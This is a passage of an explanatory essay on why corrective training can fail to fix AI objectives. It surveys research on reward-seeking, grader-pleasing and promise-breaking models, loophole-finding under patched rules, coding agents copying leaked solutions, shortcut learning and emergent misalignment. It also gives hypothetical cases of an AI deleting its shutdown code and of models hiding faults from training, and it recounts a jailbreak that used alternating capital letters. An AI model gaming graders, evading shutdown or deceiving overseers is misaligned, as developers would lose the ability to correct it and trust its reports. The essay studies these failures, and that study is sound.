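A missing feature is hardest to notice when it is correlated with one the robot knows about. When Bobu and colleagues repeated the body-avoidance experiment from a different starting position, some people's movements also kept the cup well away from the laptop. From such a demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took a short route past the laptop, and their demonstrations again produced low confidence.

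Suppose the person sits at the left end of a table, with the laptop 20 centimetres to her right. The robot can carry the cup across the table anywhere from 10 to 90 centimetres from her. She guides it across at 90, and the robot learns to stay as far from the laptop as it can. This works until someone moves the laptop to the right-hand end of the table, 100 centimetres from her. The path farthest from the laptop is now the one 10 centimetres from her, so the robot carries hot coffee almost over her lap.

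A robot is carrying coffee over a woman's lap, and she pushes it to the right, towards her laptop. If the robot treats every push as meaningful, it lowers the weight it gives to avoiding laptops. When the laptop goes back to its old place beside her, the robot has less reason to stay away from the laptop or the woman, so an accurate correction has made it worse at the original task. A robot that infers β would probably be unable to explain the push and would go on carrying coffee over her lap.

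### What one sentence can't express

More recent robots use vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies don't rely on a designer's list of features. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated household tasks that neither had trained on. One researcher sorted the instructions that each policy failed, 133 cases in all, into four kinds.

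| Failure | What the robot does | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the task | Takes the bowl in the middle of the picture, not the middle bowl of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Misidentifies an object | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Moves inaccurately | Reaches the right object but grasps too high | 23% | 22% |
| Loses the plan | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

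For inaccurate movements, a person watched a failed attempt and wrote a correction such as "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s". A language model converted this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system added that adjustment to the policy's movements on the next attempt. This fixed 65 of 139 failures on tasks the policy had trained on and 33 of 328 on new ones. On a real arm whose base the researchers had moved, successes at picking up and placing familiar objects rose from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30. Attempts to fold a shirt or stack boxes failed every time, with or without a correction.

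Nudges could not fix over 70 per cent of the failing instructions, because a nudge can't express "the other bowl". Kwon and colleagues compare this to a misspecified hypothesis space, except that here the limit is in the form of the correction. A person could nudge the arm left to the correct bowl, but the policy would still target the middle of the picture, and the nudge would fail as soon as someone rearranged the bowls.

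The successes didn't involve learning either, because the researchers left the policy unchanged and only replayed each nudge. This could do harm when nothing was wrong. On a task with a microwave, one correction rescued 5 of 9 failed attempts but spoiled 8 of the 41 that would have succeeded. The researchers also didn't compare the corrections with just trying again, so luck may explain some of the simulated rescues.

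### Right answers by wrong methods

Even a learner that can represent the intended objective may never get feedback that favours it. In *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) give the example of a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and putting a minus sign in front because both numbers are negative. This gives the right answer, −3, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3. Marking the first answer correct is accurate feedback, but it supports the student's rule as much as the proper one.

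Evidence doesn't change the relative odds of the two framings if both predict it equally well, as with the manager's repeated complaints about missing prices. A hundred questions with the larger number first would look like varied practice but leave this student's rule unchanged.

Imran and Bulathwela studied 20,964 student answers to 15 multiple-choice maths questions, each with a short explanation from the student. About 62 per cent of the answers were correct. Students chose the right answer through flawed reasoning in 1.6 per cent of all cases, or roughly one in 40 correct answers. Two questions accounted for 71 per cent of these cases, and both allowed a flawed method to reach the right answer.

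Reading the explanations was of limited help. The best of the three language models tested found 84 per cent of the hidden misconceptions, but it also wrongly flagged 18 per cent of students whose reasoning was sound. In every 1,000 answers, it would flag about 13 real cases and 108 false alarms. Changing the question is easier. The teacher Craig Barton's rule is that a student with a key misconception shouldn't be able to answer correctly, and reversing the two numbers in the subtraction is enough to meet it.

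### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

The same problem is harder to solve when the teacher doesn't know all the answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and understands what happens there better than its owners do. The owners train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where they are confident of the answer. The system might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. These two strategies give the same answers whenever the person is right, but different answers if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

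Accurate feedback cannot distinguish a system that answers truthfully from one that predicts what the judges will believe, and mistaken feedback favours the predictor. If the owners judge 1,000 cases and are fooled in 10, the truthful system earns credit for 990 answers, while a perfect predictor earns credit for all 1,000. More training of the same kind would then strengthen the predictor, however varied the questions were. The owners could try to separate the two by hiding one camera from the judges and scoring answers against its recording. But a system could pass this test by predicting what people with all the cameras would believe, and it would still be wrong whenever the full footage misled them.

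### Training that favours the grader

A similar ambiguity arises when language models are trained with reinforcement learning, where an automated grader usually scores their outputs. A model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model behave identically.

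To test whether a model was following the grader or trying to please users, the researchers changed what it believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy switched to the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader. The preferences had to conflict because when documents described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it, so writing code in the grader's style could have been an attempt to please users.

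Before the method could be used to find a model's unknown loyalties, it had to work on models whose loyalties were known. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the user-pleasing model put users ahead of the grader, possibly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

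They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general.

The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

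| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often as it did in the 87 per cent condition. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent figure might conclude that the correction had worked, but the model would apparently break promises again if it came to believe that graders rewarded something else.

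This result may not generalize, because it comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) replicated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. So the Olmo result could mean either that the method failed there or that the training didn't produce reward-seeking.

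### When variety helps the wrong framing

Moving the coin in CoinRun helped because it separated "go right" from "get the coin". But it can't separate "get the coin" from "get whatever earns reward", because the coin earns the reward wherever it is placed. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about language models. Developers usually deal with a misleading shortcut by adding cases where it fails, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those cases too.

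More varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* proposes that diversity is one such pressure and that it favours reward-seeking.

Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 10,000 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Each round in which a strategy works multiplies its weight by 1.01. After 2,000 rounds in a single environment, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If the developers instead spread the 2,000 rounds evenly over ten environments, each with its own equally common trick, each trick works in only 200 rounds,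 while the general strategy works in all 2,000. The general strategy ends up about 6,000 times as common as any one trick.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* is more careful and gives a similar result. Enough diversity in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. Neither calculation shows that reward-seeking will beat the intended objective, because "do what the instructions ask" also works in every environment. Diversity eliminates narrow tricks, but the choice between these two general strategies depends on how common each was at the start and how often the grader rewards something the instructions didn't ask for.

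Varied corrections therefore help when the wrong framing depends on a detail that the trainer can change while the feedback stays correct, such as the position of a coin or the order of two numbers. They don't help against a framing that refers to the feedback itself, because it will fit whatever feedback the trainer gives.

### Can starting tendencies or better tests settle it?

When feedback fits several objectives equally well, the learner may still adopt the intended one, because its starting tendencies may favour it. Language models, for example, are trained on a great deal of text about what people mean by their requests before they receive any rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that could score as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

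Studies of reinforcement learning give some support to this reply. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a simple formula for how much a behaviour gains from one batch of training:

gain = learning constant × share of attempts that show the behaviour × average advantage in reward

If two behaviours have the same advantage, but one appears in 1 per cent of attempts and the other in 50 per cent, the logarithm of the rare one's weight gains a fiftieth as much per batch. A model that hardly ever reasons about its grader would therefore learn to do so slowly at first, which my invented example ignored. The report found that behaviour before reinforcement learning predicts behaviour afterwards, but that a behaviour's frequency can change dramatically. Predictions improved when they also accounted for how much reward each behaviour earned.

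A model's starting tendencies can also keep a wrong framing in place. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model plays games in which a familiar key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. Training generally moved the model towards the better choice and closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the untrained model and the best possible player. But when the model rarely tried the hammer, training cut the already small probability of choosing it by between a quarter and a half. Reward can't strengthen an action a model doesn't take. If a model has misunderstood its objective and almost never does what its trainers intended, rewards may push it further from the intended behaviour.

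Developers may be able to predict some of this. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked internal features of a model as it trained on school maths problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether training then strengthened or weakened it, though the size of the change varied. A developer who already had a measure of reward-seeking could check before training whether reward-seeking correlated with reward.

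The other reply is to design tests on which the rival objectives would lead to different behaviour, as a teacher does by reversing the subtraction. Højmark and colleagues' fictional documents are such a test. They work where ordinary test cases can't because they change the model's beliefs about the feedback. A capable model may recognise a simpler version as a test. When the researchers stated the grader's and users' preferences directly in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the users' style.

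A developer who finds reward-seeking in this way still has to remove it. Rewarding the model for siding with users over the grader may not help, because a reward-seeking model can learn that graders reward this in such tests and do it to get the reward, just as it did in the original training.

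## Why patches multiply, and when a learner generalises from them

The third premise of the argument against piecemeal correction is that an exception is easier to learn than a new framing. If that were always true, developers would have to keep adding patches. But a learner might pick up what its patches have in common, and after a few of them, that shared rule may be easier to learn than another exception.

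### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described how patches can fail when a system searches for the best way to do something. Suppose the system chooses whichever action scores highest on some measure U. Its developers dislike the result, so they add a penalty P that covers it, and the system now maximises U − P. Whatever made the first action score well still counts under U, so if a slightly different action has nearly the same effect and P doesn't cover it, that action is likely to be the new best. Yudkowsky called this the nearest unblocked strategy. People who obey only the letter of a tax law often respond similarly when a government closes a loophole, by finding another one close to it.

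Stuart Armstrong used the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to show how patches multiply. Suppose the robot takes the fastest permitted route through a shop. One route breaks a white vase and takes 10.0 seconds, another breaks a blue vase and takes 10.1, and a careful route that breaks nothing takes 14. If the owner bans breaking white vases, the robot breaks the blue one. It takes the careful route only after the owner's bans rule out every faster one. If there were 40 faster routes, each breaking a different colour of vase and taking a tenth of a second longer than the last, the owner would need 40 bans.

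Raising the penalty for a white vase from five seconds to five thousand doesn't help, because the blue route still takes 10.1 seconds. A single penalty of just over four seconds for breaking any vase would solve the problem. An owner who knows roughly how long careful cleaning takes could also notice that the robot had switched to the blue route, because the ban slowed it by only a tenth of a second instead of the expected four seconds.

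Yudkowsky's argument has three preconditions. First, the system must search for whatever scores well, so that it moves to the next option when developers block one. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the close substitutes. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who bans the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every drug that resembles heroin. Third, the system must lack a complete account of what its developers value. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so programmers don't need to patch it one position at a time.

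*Patch resistance*, an article on Arbital, a wiki that covered AI alignment, calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still have a solution. One of the two main causes the article gives is that sometimes almost any goal gives the system a reason to misbehave. For example, a system that can achieve more by staying on might delete its shutdown code. If its developers penalise that, it might write a program that restarts it after a shutdown.

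The other cause is that people's values are complicated. In Arbital's example, developers who want a happier world tell an AI to make people smile, and it proposes pinning their mouths into position. They change the goal to pleasure, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes altering people's genes so that their bodies produce opiates. Each new goal is still much simpler than what the developers want, so pursuing it to the limit produces a result they don't want.

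### Patching rules against a search

An early real case comes from Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a 1981 tournament with the help of Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb. Eurisko tested designs in some 10,000 simulated battles, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships in the rear as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones.

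The organisers slowed down such swaps for 1982. Housman drafted other changes in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), noting that some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result. Lenat won again, and wrote that the new rules had introduced more loopholes than they removed, including one that made it worthwhile for a damaged ship to sink itself rather than slow down the fleet.

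The next-best strategy may look nothing like the one it replaces, so "nearest" is best understood as nearest in score. *Hobby Pages* (2025), a gaming blog, describes the 1982 fleet as almost the opposite of the heavily armoured 1981 fleet, though its author couldn't find the 1982 fleet list. Eurisko is also weak evidence about what programs do on their own. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first win, and *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* argues that even 40 per cent for the program is probably too much.

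Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated patching more systematically in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated settings with written rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations, removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write plans that scored well under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. After each round, the system turned successful exploits into written patches and added them to the model's instructions. Later plans that violated a patch earned no reward.

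In the settings based on real regulations, the model's plans covered 61 per cent of the loopholes that the removed amendments had closed. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of these settings, scores usually peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes to the end. Later plans often reused earlier mechanisms, reworded to comply with the patches. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

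The experiment's design favoured patches multiplying. The scoring rules never changed, and a plan earned extra reward for beating the best score so far. Many patches banned a plan's visible features but left its mechanism alone. Language models also simulated the institutions and judged whether plans matched the historical loopholes. The results are good evidence about patches that act as obstacles to an unchanged goal, but a learner that uses patches to work out the goal is in a different situation.

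Patches can work well when developers can remove the opportunity to exploit a flaw. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that found copies of the correct solutions in their working environment, such as in a project's version history or leftover build files. In one early run, agents did this in 12 per cent of all attempts at one set of tasks and in 43 per cent of rewarded attempts. The developers removed the leaks they had identified, so agents could no longer copy those solutions, and protected the test files from tampering. In another set of tasks, training had repeatedly collapsed, partly because a lenient grader accepted invalid tool calls. The developers tightened the checks, shortened the attempts and gave no reward for malformed calls, and training then stayed stable for 100 steps. Other exploits may have remained.

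### Patches as examples of a wider rule

Armstrong suggested that a learner could try to work out what its patches are for. A robot whose owner has banned breaking white, blue, red and black vases might conclude that it shouldn't break vases at all. Every patch requires some generalisation, since even the ban on white vases has to apply in every room and every kind of light.

Whether the robot should generalise depends partly on whether the general rule is shorter to state than the list of exceptions. We can measure length in bits, each of which settles one yes-or-no choice. Suppose each exception takes 5 bits, enough to pick one colour out of 32, and the general rule "don't break vases" takes 20.

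| Number of bans | Length of the list | Length of the general rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 bits | 20 bits |
| 4 | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 5 | 25 bits | 20 bits |
| 6 | 30 bits | 20 bits |

The rule is shorter than the list from the fifth exception on. A common way to prefer simple explanations is to halve a hypothesis's initial probability for every bit needed to state it. A learner that does this favours the list by 32,768 to 1 after one ban, but favours the rule by 32 to 1 after five and by 1,024 to 1 after six. So the third premise can be true of the first few patches and false of later ones. The patches have to differ, like the manager's complaints about prices, deadlines and legal risks, because a second ban on white vases doesn't make the list longer. But if the robot has been breaking green vases for weeks without complaint, its experience fits the list better than the rule.

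The lengths also depend on which concepts the learner has. Arbital gives an example from the history of AI. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. When researchers tried to express such reasoning in formal logic, they needed more and more special cases. Causal models later expressed it compactly by treating burglars and earthquakes as separate causes of the alarm. Similarly, a robot with no concept of breaking might need 200 bits for the general rule, and the list of bans would stay shorter until the forty-first ban. A robot that already had the concept might need only 3 bits, so the rule would be shorter than the list after one ban.

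Understanding the rule isn't enough, though. A robot that aims only to finish quickly could work out exactly what the owner means and still take the fastest route that nobody has banned. Armstrong's proposal requires the patches to change the robot's goal. Liu and colleagues' model had the growing list of patches in its instructions, but its training rewarded plans that got around them.

### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

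The shortest rule that explains the patches may also be one that nobody intended. Suppose "avoid whatever makes the owner object" takes 12 bits, which makes it shorter than the list of bans from the third ban on. Like reward-seeking, this rule fits all further feedback, so "don't break vases" remains 8 bits longer, or 256 times less likely, however many colours the owner adds to the list. To separate the two rules, someone would have to penalise the robot for a breakage that the owner would never have noticed. Armstrong raised a similar worry, asking whether an AI might just learn to manipulate the person who supplies the patches.

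One reply is that capable models already share the relevant human concepts. A child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so "don't break things" should be a short rule for them too, perhaps shorter than any rule about what the owner will notice.

Models sometimes learn broad lessons from narrow examples. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that training models on minor ways of cheating for reward led them to cheat in new ways, and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. As with emergent misalignment, these models generalised from bad examples, but models don't always generalise so well from prohibitions. In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that ChatGPT once refused to explain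 how to make methamphetamine but answered when the same question was written in alternating capital and small letters. ChatGPT understood the question well enough to answer it, but its training had produced a narrower rule than its developers wanted.

### Suppressing one shortcut at a time

With image classifiers, researchers can test more directly whether patches generalise, because they can control which misleading cues, called shortcuts, the training pictures contain. Like "go right" in CoinRun, a shortcut gives the right answer in training but not elsewhere.

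*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset. Each picture shows a car against a town or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Both match in about 90 per cent of pictures, and neither matches in 0.25 per cent.

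The researchers compared standard training with methods for removing shortcuts. One of these, group DRO, gives more weight to whichever group of training pictures the classifier handles worst, but it needs labels that identify the groups. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost when one or both cues were misleading.

| Training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Loss, background misleads | Loss, object misleads | Loss, both mislead |
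|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, backgrounds labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, objects labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the loss from a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the loss from a misleading background. Three other methods that used labels for only one shortcut showed the same pattern. But either correction also reduced the loss when both cues were misleading, so the classifier improved on the hardest pictures while getting worse at some easier ones.

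The researchers also found a natural example in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Many training pictures of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. The watermark raised classifiers' accuracy on actual cartons by 30 points under standard training, and by 36 points after training meant to reduce reliance on texture or on backgrounds. This is weaker evidence than UrbanCars, because ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the six-point difference represents only three pictures.

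Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on top of one shared network, each on pictures altered in a different way. Another layer estimates which kind of alteration a new picture contains and weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the losses to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. The method stops the patches from interfering with one another, but developers still need to know in advance which shortcuts to patch.

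### Why fixing one cue can hurt

More recent studies have found the same effect and explained part of it. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on pictures with backgrounds, watermarks or both. Backgrounds were the stronger shortcut. Classifiers trained with both did better on unfamiliar pictures than those trained with backgrounds alone, apparently because the watermark made them rely less on the background. They infer that removing a weak shortcut may make a model rely more on a strong one.

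Alavi (2026) shows mathematically in *Peel, Don't Whack* that fixing one shortcut can do harm even if reliance on the other stays the same. In a simple linear classifier, each cue adds to the total for the right answer when it helps and subtracts from it when it misleads. The answer is right if the total is above zero. As an invented example, suppose the car's shape counts for 3, the background for 2 and the object for 4.

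| Picture | No fix | Background fixed | Object fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues help | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Only the background misleads | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Only the object misleads | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Both cues mislead | −3 | −1 | 1 |

When only the object misleads, fixing the background turns a right answer into a wrong one, because the background had been offsetting part of the object's influence. The worst total still improves, from −3 to −1. Fixing the object makes every answer right, even though the classifier still uses the background. In Alavi's model, developers can stop once the intended feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, so local correction can work without finding every fault, provided they fix the strongest ones.

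Alavi found the predicted pattern in photographs of land and water birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Fixing the background reduced accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Fixing the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 per cent with the background fixed, to 85.8 per cent with the watermark fixed, and to 98.2 per cent with both fixed.

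Fixing some of the classifier's shortcuts didn't fix the others. In an experiment with eight artificial cues, Alavi corrected the classifier's reliance on four, and accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on pictures where only the remaining cues were misleading. Of the 15 groups of such pictures, 11 got significantly worse results and none got better ones. But this classifier had learned only from small pictures of cats and dogs, so it had no existing concept of an irrelevant decoration to generalise with.

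A mistaken patch can also be worse than an incomplete one. Alavi's fixes altered the training pictures, for instance by swapping the background. In classifiers with only the background shortcut fixed, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent when 5 per cent of the altered pictures showed the wrong kind of bird for their label. Classifiers with both shortcuts fixed tolerated more errors.

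In language models, fixing one bias can shift training towards another. The reward models that score answers during training often give higher scores to long ones, so developers may add a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. One plausible reason is that hedging makes answers longer, and reward models already tend to give confident answers higher scores.

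The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and the length of the answers would have thought the patch had worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful fix from a substitution. Developers need to examine the answers the model gives after training and measure other biases as well as the one they targeted. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such fixes, and none reported enough evidence to distinguish a fix from a substitution.

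### Finding failures and training them away

Scott Alexander describes a plan for AI safety that accepts the need for many patches. A new model's goals will start out as a mess that partly matches what its developers want. Alexander pictures them as a landscape with peaks, where training has produced good behaviour, and troughs, where it hasn't. As people use the model, they find troughs, and developers fill them in by training it on the right answers. Developers can also search for troughs with honeypots, situations that tempt the model to misbehave. They might have a trusted AI invent a million strange situations and report the model's worst responses. They would continue for months, until any remaining troughs were too small to matter.

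The plan doesn't require anyone to understand the model's goals or define good behaviour in general. It doesn't require each correction to generalise far, although it would go faster if each did. It could also succeed without anyone finding every fault, as in Alavi's model. Alexander thinks it might work in a perfect world.

The success of patching depends partly on how rare the important failures are. Suppose a model fails in one situation in ten million. A million random tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding the failure, but the model will fail about a hundred times in a billion requests. Honeypots can improve the odds of finding it if developers guess correctly where to look. Some situations are hard to test. Alexander suggests that a model might behave well on short tasks and badly on long ones, because nobody has time to train it on examples that last for years.

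Faults can also hide one another. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, changing one cue rarely changed the classifier's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that looked only for changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured how far each change shifted the classifier's score found all eight. Developers may therefore find more faults by measuring shifts in the score than by waiting for wrong answers.

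Alexander's most important precondition is that the model doesn't resist. A model acting to preserve its goals could hide its troughs or pretend that training had removed them. Optimists hope to catch this by looking for signs of lying in the model's internal activity, or by building honeypots that a model can never distinguish from real use. The most optimistic share Armstrong's hope that a model can infer the rest from a few examples.

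Alexander's deeper worry is that the plan will work just well enough that nobody has a reason to fill the remaining troughs, which might lie in places that never matter in ordinary use. If developers then used the patched model to design and align its successors, it could instill its slightly wrong goals in them more firmly than training had instilled those goals in it.

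## What corrective training changes inside a model, and what it leaves

After developers train a model to stop making a mistake, they can see that its answers have changed, but not what produced the change. The model may now be doing the intended task, or it may have kept its old way of working and stopped using it only on inputs that resemble the corrections. To find out which, researchers examine the network's internals or test the model on kinds of inputs the corrections didn't cover.

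### When two networks work in the same way

Two image classifiers can recognise photographs of cows equally well while one relies on the animal's shape and the other on the grass behind it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) define a network's mechanism by which changes to the input don't raise its error. They change one feature at a time, such as the background, and call the network invariant to that change if its error doesn't rise. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes. The two cow classifiers are not, because replacing the grass with a beach would raise only the second one's error.

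The researchers connect this definition to how training works. Imagine a landscape in which each point is one possible setting of all the network's weights, and the height is its loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are on some set of examples. Training walks downhill to a low place, and there are many low places. To compare two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, one can blend them:

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₁ + t θ₂

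As t goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from the first network to the second. If its loss never exceeds the average of the two networks' losses, weighted by the same t, a straight low-loss path connects them. Otherwise, there is a barrier between them. Reordering the units in a layer changes the weights but not what the network does, so the comparison has to account for reordering first.

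Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if there is a loss barrier on the straight path between them. They show this for a small network in a simplified setting, and their experiments on larger networks agree. The converse mostly held too, since they found curved low-loss paths between networks with different mechanisms but no straight ones. In theory, there are exceptions when the two mechanisms are about equally complex.

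Earlier research found that a straight low-loss path usually connects a model's weights before and after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning may often leave the model's mechanism unchanged. That doesn't strictly follow, because there are exceptions, but it can be tested directly.

### Clean examples can leave a misleading cue in place

Lubana and colleagues added a 3 × 3 pixel box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, such as planes and cats. The box's position depended on the class, so a network could identify the class from the box alone. They trained networks on these pictures and then fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without boxes.

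The table shows results for networks that had boxes in 60 per cent of their original training pictures. For the last column, the researchers replaced the photograph under the box with another and counted the answers that matched the box. A network that ignored boxes would score about 10 per cent in that column by chance.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Right box, different photograph |
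|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small steps | 76% | 99% | 18% | 90% |
| Ordinary, medium steps | 76% | 98% | 24% | 83% |
| Final layer only | 72% | 95% | 36% | 57% |
| Connectivity-based | 74% | 72% | 73% | 9% |

On pictures without boxes, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than the researchers' method. A developer who tested only on such pictures would have chosen the fine-tuned network, which still followed the box in almost every picture that had one.

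The clean pictures could hardly have corrected this, because none of them shows a box in a misleading place, so following boxes was not penalised during fine-tuning. The result therefore supports the fourth premise, that the corrected cases miss the ones that matter, more than it supports the third. Training on pictures with randomly placed boxes would have penalised the old rule directly, as training with randomly placed coins did in CoinRun.

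Ordinary fine-tuning did change the mechanism in two situations. The first was when the researchers used a large learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights bigger. Large adjustments also tend to damage what the network has usefully learned, and it may then need about as many examples as a new network would. The second was when every original training picture had a box in the right place. Those networks had learned nothing about the photographs themselves, so they had to learn a new skill to handle clean pictures, which made their more complete misunderstanding easier to correct.

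Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the researchers' alternative, minimises three quantities together:

total loss = error on clean pictures + barrier term + invariance term / number of classes

The barrier term picks random points on the straight line between the network's current weights and its old ones, and raises the loss on boxed pictures there to a set level. This forces the network out of the region where it started, but it could end up with any different mechanism, including another bad one. The invariance term guides it to the right one by making its internal summary of each class the same with and without boxes. Removing either term made the results worse.

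The method needs boxed pictures as well as clean ones, so it had more to learn from than ordinary fine-tuning did. Someone also has to know which cue to remove. The method didn't always succeed. On a harder collection with a hundred classes, where 90 per cent of the original pictures contained boxes, the repaired network still gave the answer indicated by the box 46 per cent of the time when the photograph under it was different.

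### Good data can confine a fault to certain prompts

Researchers can run a similar test on language models by giving them a fault and then trying to train it away. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code. They tried to prevent it by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent.

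The standard test for this fault has eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time at every mix of up to 90 per cent insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the coding examples.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, code-like prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like prompt |
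|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, reducing the share of bad data from 90 to 20 per cent hardly reduced misalignment under the code-like prompt. The good data mostly changed where the misalignment appeared. The misalignment also extended beyond code. Under that prompt, the models gave the same wide range of harmful answers as models trained only on insecure code.

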